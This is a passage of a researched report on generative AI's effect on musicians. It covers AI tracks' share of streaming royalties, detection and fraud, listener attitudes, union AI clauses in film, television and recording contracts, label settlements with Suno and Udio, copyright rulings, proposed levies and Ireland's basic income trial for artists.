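Both sets of figures depend on Deezer's software. Deezer claims the software misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks, but Wu and colleagues found that simple changes, such as compressing the file or shifting the pitch, could easily fool it. A successful AI song disguised this way would count as human-made. The figures also leave out songs in which a musician used AI for only one part. The true share of listening that involves AI must therefore be higher, though nobody knows by how much.

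### What AI tracks have cost musicians

Royalties for AI tracks come out of the same pool as human musicians' royalties. Wu and colleagues estimate that AI tracks took about $13.4 million from Spotify's pool in five months. That was 0.3 percent of the total, so a musician who would otherwise have received $10,000 lost about $30. Wu and colleagues assume that a play is worth the same in every country, but even if their estimate were several times too low, the average loss would be small.

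The loss may be much larger in particular kinds of music. AI-generated sleep music competes directly with people who record sleep music and hardly at all with Taylor Swift. Spotify's recommendations may reflect this separation. Wu and colleagues found that 84 percent of human-made tracks led to no recommendations of AI tracks, while 93 percent of AI tracks led to recommendations of other AI tracks. This matters for the middle tier because a tiny share of total royalties could still be a large share of what one group of musicians earns.

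Income among AI tracks is very unequal. More than three-quarters of those with enough plays to earn royalties made less than $10 each in the five months, and only 1,632 made more than $1,000. Many makers respond by releasing large numbers of songs. Only 2.7 percent of artists with AI tracks released more than 30 a month, but by October 2025 this group produced most of the AI music on Spotify.

Low costs make the strategy worthwhile. Wu and colleagues calculate that someone could make and distribute 6,000 songs for about $126, or two cents each. Their other figures imply that the average AI track earned roughly $1.50 in five months. Most earned nothing, but someone with thousands of tracks can profit if only a few of them succeed.

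Distributors, the companies that deliver independent musicians' songs to streaming services, did little to stop this. Wu and colleagues sent eight AI songs to each of eleven distributors. Nine of them, including four that officially banned AI music, accepted all eight.

Fraud can also take money from human musicians if a service fails to detect it. Deezer excludes fraudulent streams from its royalty payments and says the effect on human artists' income there is minimal. It found that 8 percent of its streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Even if AI tracks accounted for 3 percent of streams and 85 percent of those were fraudulent, they would make up less than a third of the fraudulent streams. Most of this fraud therefore does not depend on AI music, though AI gives fraudsters a cheap supply of tracks.

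AI imitations threaten some musicians more directly. TIME reports that Sony Music said in March 2026 it had asked for the removal of more than 135,000 AI songs impersonating its artists. Famous performers are the most attractive targets, but they also have large companies to find the copies and demand their removal.

### Why listeners have not switched

Poor sound is probably not the main reason AI songs get so few plays. In a 2025 test by the polling firm Ipsos for Deezer, 97 percent of people failed to tell two AI songs from one human-made song. In an experiment described in ProMarket, people were on average more inclined to replay the AI songs than the human ones. When they learned that AI had made the songs, they became less inclined to replay them and less willing to pay. This effect came mainly from pop listeners.

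Attitudes to AI music have worsened. Michigan Public cites a survey by the music-data company Luminate in which interest fell between May and November as some people went from positive to negative. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 69 percent of respondents in the latest Ipsos survey, which covered 9,000 people in eight countries, thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. The figure measures public fears, and most respondents had no special knowledge of artists' incomes.

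Many people hear AI music without knowing it. About 74 percent of streaming users in the survey believed their playlists contained no fully AI-generated songs, but nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one. These newcomers may not be typical, and one AI song in a library of hundreds takes little from human musicians. Still, the gap between what listeners believe and what their playlists contain strengthens the case for labeling AI music. Deezer already does this, and planned to add a switch by the end of 2026 that removes AI music from search results.

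Listeners also seem less attached to AI acts. On Spotify, the typical human musician's songs after a first big hit received 16 times as many plays per day as the earlier ones, compared with five times as many for AI acts. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Wu and colleagues defined a hit as a song in the top 1 percent of its own category, and a top human song has far more plays than a top AI song. Still, the result is consistent with people following performers partly for who they are.

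### Advertising, library and background music

Streaming figures provide little evidence about the markets where musicians seem easiest to replace. These include advertising music, background music for shops, and library music, which composers record in advance for film-makers and broadcasters to license.

Nobody seems to have published a good before-and-after study of earnings in any of these fields, or of voice actors' earnings. Researchers can collect contracts from Upwork and uploads from Pixiv, but companies negotiate most of this work privately. So the prediction that most jingle writing will disappear remains untested.

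Stock images are the best available guide to what may happen to library music. Both are ready-made works that customers license for commercial use, often with little interest in who made them. If library music followed the same course, customers would license more music overall, sales of human recordings would fall by about a quarter, and many composers would leave. Music might turn out differently, since a film-maker can ask a composer to revise a cue after seeing the edit. Much of the income at stake belongs to middle-tier musicians, because few stars make their living from library tracks.

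### The forecast of a quarter of income at risk

The most widely quoted estimate of future losses comes from the consultancy PMP Strategy and CISAC, an international federation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. In 2024 they forecast that AI would put nearly 25 percent of music creators' revenue, as much as €4 billion, at risk by 2028.

The calculation estimates how much of a projected income AI could take. The result depends on how quickly AI music spreads and how often it replaces human work, neither of which anyone could observe in 2024. Income "at risk" also may not be lost. Deezer took part in the study, repeats the forecast in its announcements and now sells AI-detection software. CISAC represents the people whose income it says is in danger. Both have reasons to stress the threat, though they may be right.

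So far, AI tracks earn a much smaller share of streaming royalties than forecast. Their share of Spotify's royalties would have to grow about eightyfold from its early 2026 level to reach a quarter. Uploads of AI tracks have grown very fast, but tracks earn nothing without listeners.

Total industry income has not fallen either. Global recorded music revenue passed $31.7 billion for the first time, according to AI Musicpreneur's *IFPI Global Music Report 2026 AI findings*. But creators' income could fall while the industry's revenue rises, for example if record companies earned more from AI licensing and passed little of the money on. The forecast also covers creators' income more broadly, so large losses in advertising and library music could make it more accurate without appearing in Spotify's royalties.

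## Union contracts, licences and law on generative AI, 2023 to 2026

Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly to win limits on generative AI. *Generative AI in Movies and TV*, an overview by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes the contracts they ratified that autumn as attempts to protect members from replacement. Musicians, singers and video-game actors have since negotiated their own AI terms. Record companies have licensed their catalogues to song-generator companies they had sued. Courts have started to rule on whether AI companies may train on other people's work without permission.

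Hardly anyone has published figures on how much these measures have paid out or how many jobs they have saved. The best evidence of results comes from Ireland's basic income for artists, which began shortly before ChatGPT's release and was unrelated to AI.

### Writers and actors

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) won rules that stop studios from crediting AI in place of a writer or using an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit. Studios also cannot make a writer use AI, and they must disclose any AI-written material they give a writer. The rules protect writers who already have a job, but they do not require studios to hire as many writers as before.

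The guild's 2026 renewal, which WGA (2026) summarises, keeps those rules. It also requires studios to notify the guild in writing if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but the summary mentions no set payment. Writers' more urgent problem in these talks was their health fund, which had been strained by fewer jobs and rising medical costs. The guild expects the deal to bring the fund at least $321 million.

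In 2023 the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, concentrated on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of particular actors. A studio needs the actor's consent, and when it makes the replica with the actor's help, it generally pays the actor for the days of work the replica replaces. By 2026 the union also had to deal with synthetic performers, which are not copies of any one person, such as the AI-generated "actress" Tilly Norwood.

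Under the 2026 contract, studios agreed to use union actors "overwhelmingly", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must negotiate with the union and show that it would add "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the contract does not define that phrase, though the producer must compare the synthetic performer with both a human actor and a digital replica. If the producer and the union cannot agree, the union can go to arbitration and ask for more than a human actor would have earned. If it could ask only for the actor's wage, a producer would lose little by breaking the rule.

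The AFM's radio agreements of 1937 and 1938 are the closest precedent, since they also committed employers to keep hiring people. But those agreements set sums that anyone could check, whereas an arbitrator will have to decide what "overwhelmingly" means. The promise also does not bind producers without a union contract.

### What film studios owe musicians for AI music

The American Federation of Musicians' *Basic Theatrical Motion Picture Agreement of 2024* (2024) requires studios to pay for one way of replacing studio musicians. Payment is due when a studio feeds an identified recording, which the contract calls a music prompt, into an AI system and uses the result in a film. This applies only if the result is substantially different from the prompt and sounds as if musicians were playing something new.

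| How the studio makes the new music | Payment under the AI clause, for each 15 minutes used |
|---|---|
| Prompts the AI with an orchestral recording made for the same film | Three hours' pay for each player on the recording |
| Turns one violinist's recording into a solo trumpet part | Two session fees for the violinist |
| Does either of these with a recording from a different film | The same, plus one session fee for each player |
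| Prompts the AI with a recording begun before 7 July 2024 | None |
| Types a description into a song generator | None |

The price is high enough to discourage some uses. A studio that made 30 minutes of music from a 40-player recording would owe 240 hours of pay, even if it held no new session. But it could avoid this payment by giving a text prompt to a generator trained on other recordings.

Even when the studio pays, the money may not go to the musician who loses work. In the contract's example of the violin and the trumpet, the violinist receives two extra fees, while the trumpeter the studio might otherwise have hired receives nothing. Payments for broadcasting records had the same weakness.

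The clause can also weaken an existing hiring quota. The AFM's television contract requires producers to provide certain amounts of scoring work, and each payment for 15 minutes of AI music counts as three hours towards that requirement. A studio can wait until 30 days after a film opens to tell the union that it used AI music in this way. The union can then recover money for a violation, but it cannot make the studio remove the music.

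### Singers and synthetic voices

SAG-AFTRA also represents singers, and it agreed AI terms with the largest record companies in 2024. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Agreement*, a company needs a singer's written consent before it releases a recording with a clone of their voice, and it must normally ask again for each project. A session singer receives the pay for three "sides", the unit the contract uses to price recorded songs.

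The agreement covers a voice clone only if it is recognisable as a particular singer and made solely from recordings of that singer's voice. It excludes imitations by other performers and blends of several singers' voices. A star therefore gets much better protection than a backing singer whose voice few listeners could identify.

If a singer disputes the consent and the company promptly tries in good faith to withdraw the track, the singer can claim nothing more. Otherwise, damages cannot exceed the company's net revenue from the track, so a company that breaks the rule risks little more than the money it made from the track.

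Under a more unusual rule, a label that releases a track with a wholly synthetic voice must pay streaming royalties into the Sound Recordings Distribution Fund as though a person had sung (SAG-AFTRA, *A.I. for Sound Recordings*, 2025). This arrangement is the nearest modern equivalent of the AFM's 1940s royalty fund, which also collected money on music that needed no live performer.

However, the payment is due only if the synthetic voice replaces singers the label would have hired under the contract, and only if US copyright protects the recording. US copyright requires a human author, so a label might owe nothing for a song it made entirely with AI. The contract does not cover songs that Suno's customers make and release themselves. The labels' duty to report licences of synthetic-voice tracks and bargain over them ends on 31 December 2026, when the whole contract expires. No figures seem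 to be available on what the labels have paid under these terms.

### The record companies' deals with Suno and Udio

Universal, Warner and other record companies sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. They accused both of copying huge numbers of recordings to train song generators whose output would compete with human musicians. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. Paste's *Musicians union sues UMG and Warner Music over AI use* reported that, as of June 2026, Universal was still suing Suno, and Sony had settled with neither company. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reported that Sony's cases were heading for a ruling on fair use.

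According to mxdwn, the settlements let the AI companies train new models on music by artists who had opted in, and the labels said those artists would be compensated. Users of Udio's planned app, Starstruck, would choose a participating artist and one of that artist's recordings, then generate a cover, a remix or a new song. The artist's rights holders would own the result.

An app like this could extend the reach of a famous singer's work, much as records did, because most users will probably pick a name they know. Artists whom nobody picks would gain little from opting in, unless the licence also pays them for training.

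The companies have not disclosed what share artists get. The labels have promised to compensate artists who opt in, but Houghton (2026), in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*, writes that the labels keep all the proceeds. Both could be true if Houghton is referring to session musicians, who usually have no royalty contract. Independent artists have no large label to negotiate for them, and some have turned to class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of a whole group (Boisvert, 2026, *Class Action Lawyers Fight for Indie Artists Exploited by Generative AI Training*).

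### Session musicians sue the labels

The AFM sued Universal and two Warner labels in June 2026 under a type of clause it first won in the 1940s. The clause requires a label that uses a recording for a purpose not covered by the union's recording contract to tell the union and pay the musicians again. They receive what they would have earned if they had made the recording for that purpose. The clause covers recordings made since January 1954.

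The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) argues that training AI is such a new use. It alleges that the labels have not paid the musicians or identified the recordings the labels licensed. It quotes the labels' lawsuits, which accused the AI companies of "replacing the work of human artists".

The labels asked the court in August to dismiss the case, arguing that the clause contains no pay scale for AI and that the union should settle the matter in contract talks. The lack of a pay scale is the union's main difficulty. When a label licenses a record for a film, the AFM's film contract supplies a rate, but musicians have never had a rate for recording material to train AI. The union's claim for information looks stronger, because a label can name the recordings it licensed even if nobody has agreed a price.

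If the judge lets the case proceed, Houghton writes, the labels may have to disclose their AI licences. If he dismisses it, musicians will have to bargain from scratch. The AFM was due to resume talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records on 3 November, with demands for consent, credit and compensation. The parties appear not to have reached an agreement by early December.

Even a complete victory would pay only musicians on the licensed recordings. Painting, an AFM official, told the Federal Trade Commission that payments for training might satisfy players whose recordings the systems use, but would do little for a young cellist who is still practising (Painting, 2023, *Musicians and the rise of A.I*). He thought neither compensation nor minimum hiring rules would be enough if AI removed the jobs altogether, but he did not propose a detailed alternative.

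### What a strike can still stop

A strike today would still stop union musicians from making new records, as the AFM's did in 1942. But AI companies would keep their trained models, and the labels could go on licensing more than 70 years of existing recordings. In some kinds of work, such as background music, employers could use AI to replace the strikers.

The AFM is also about a third of the size it was in 1947. It represents 70,000 musicians, according to its Human Made, Human Paid campaign page.

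Long contracts are another obstacle, since unions normally promise not to strike while a contract is in force, and generative AI changes every few months. The writers' contract runs until May 2030 and the actors' until June 2030. Both last four years, while such contracts usually last three, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the studios asked for the extra year and the union accepted after what it considered a worthwhile offer.

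Video-game actors struck from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI, and ratified a contract in July 2025. Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* identifies the contract's AI terms as the notable changes. One clause lets performers suspend consent during a strike for the use of their digital replicas to create new material. Without it, a company could have kept generating new dialogue in a striking actor's voice. The clause does not protect against synthetic voices that don't copy a particular person.

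Lawsuits over past copying now provide some of the pressure that strikes once did. In May 2026 the record companies suing Suno asked to add 61,026 works to the 560 in their original complaint. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, so the additional works alone could in theory cost Suno about $9.2 billion. A court is unlikely to award anything near that, but the risk gives Suno a strong reason to settle. The labels hold this bargaining power because they own the recordings, whereas in 1942 the musicians held it.

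### Court rulings on training

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, won a case against OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court in November 2025. ChatGPT could reproduce much of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics, and that storing them in its weights was itself copying that needed permission. OpenAI could still appeal.

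In 1908 the US Supreme Court decided that a piano roll was not a copy because nobody could read it as music. Nobody can read lyrics in a model's weights either, but the Munich court considered it enough that the model could reproduce them. The ruling mainly helps songwriters and publishers whose lyrics a model has memorised. It gave performers nothing, and a composer whose style influenced a generator without leaving a recognisable copy would have a harder case.

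American judges have been more favourable to AI companies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay copyright owners $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The settlement covers only pirated books, so a writer whose books Anthropic bought gets no share.

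Two days after Alsup's ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but only because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm. He thought training could often be illegal if it let a company flood the market with competing works. On that reasoning, a creator's chances depend heavily on evidence that AI is displacing human work. A photographer could cite the fall in sales of human-made stock images, but a musician would have weaker evidence because AI tracks earn only a tiny share of Spotify's royalties.

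### Laws on voice and likeness

Copyright in a recording does not cover the sound of a person's voice. Many US states recognise a separate right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. In 2024 Tennessee extended its law to AI imitations of a person's voice. California passed a law the same year that cancels some contract terms allowing a digital replica to do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. The law applies when the terms lack a reasonably specific description of the uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate them.

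The Trichordist argues that these rights limit what a record company can license. A label may own a recording outright and still have no right to sell the singer's identity. If courts agree, performers could demand a separate payment or refuse permission. The article extends the argument to an instrumentalist's recognisable phrasing and technique.

Most session players would struggle to use that. A performer has to show that the public can recognise them, then find the imitation and pay for a lawsuit. Fred Waring's court victory over a radio station in 1937 was just as little use to ordinary players.

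### Levies and compensation funds

A levy on AI companies could pay people who have no contract and no recognisable voice. In December 2025 a committee set up by India's commerce ministry proposed one. AI companies could train on any work they had obtained lawfully, and creators could not refuse. The companies would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would pass it on to creators.

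A compulsory licence saves everyone from negotiating millions of separate licences, but creators lose the right to withdraw their work. In the model by Luo and colleagues, a company protected sales of human work only because creators might leave. A compulsory licence could therefore bring creators some income while removing a reason to keep buying their new work.

The committee's plan would pay people for the use of their work, whether or not they had lost income. No country seems to have set up a fund specifically for creative workers displaced by AI. Such a fund would need a way to identify those workers, which the AFM's royalty fund never had.

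### Ireland's basic income for artists

In 2022, Ireland began a three-year trial that paid 2,000 artists and other creative workers €325 a week. The government chose the recipients at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants, and researchers also followed about 1,000 of those who were not chosen. Because the selection was random, later differences between the two groups are good evidence of the payments' effects.

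Alma Economics, a consultancy, evaluated the trial for the government in September 2025. It found that recipients' monthly income from the arts rose by more than €500 on average, while their income from other work fell by about €280 and their other welfare payments fell by about €100. The payment apparently let people spend more time on their art and earn more from it, which few of the AFM's remedies can be shown to have done.

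The evaluation's best-known result is that each euro of public money produced €1.39 in benefits to society. That figure depends heavily on how the consultancy valued well-being. It estimated benefits of just over €100 million against a net cost of about €72 million. Almost €80 million of those benefits was the price it put on recipients' better mental health and satisfaction with life. Those improvements may be real and worth paying for, but without them the measured benefits would be much smaller than the cost.

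The Irish scheme most resembles the Federal Music Project of the 1930s, because taxpayers fund it and recipients do not need a private employer. Unlike the American musicians, the Irish artists did not have to be poor or perform any particular work. The government announced in October 2025 that a permanent scheme would follow.

The trial did not test whether a basic income helps people who have lost work to AI. An illustrator with few remaining clients might use the money to find new ones, or might just spend more time on drawings that don't sell. Covering a whole profession would also be expensive. Paying the Irish rate for each of the 169,800 American jobs for musicians and singers would cost about €2.9 billion a year.
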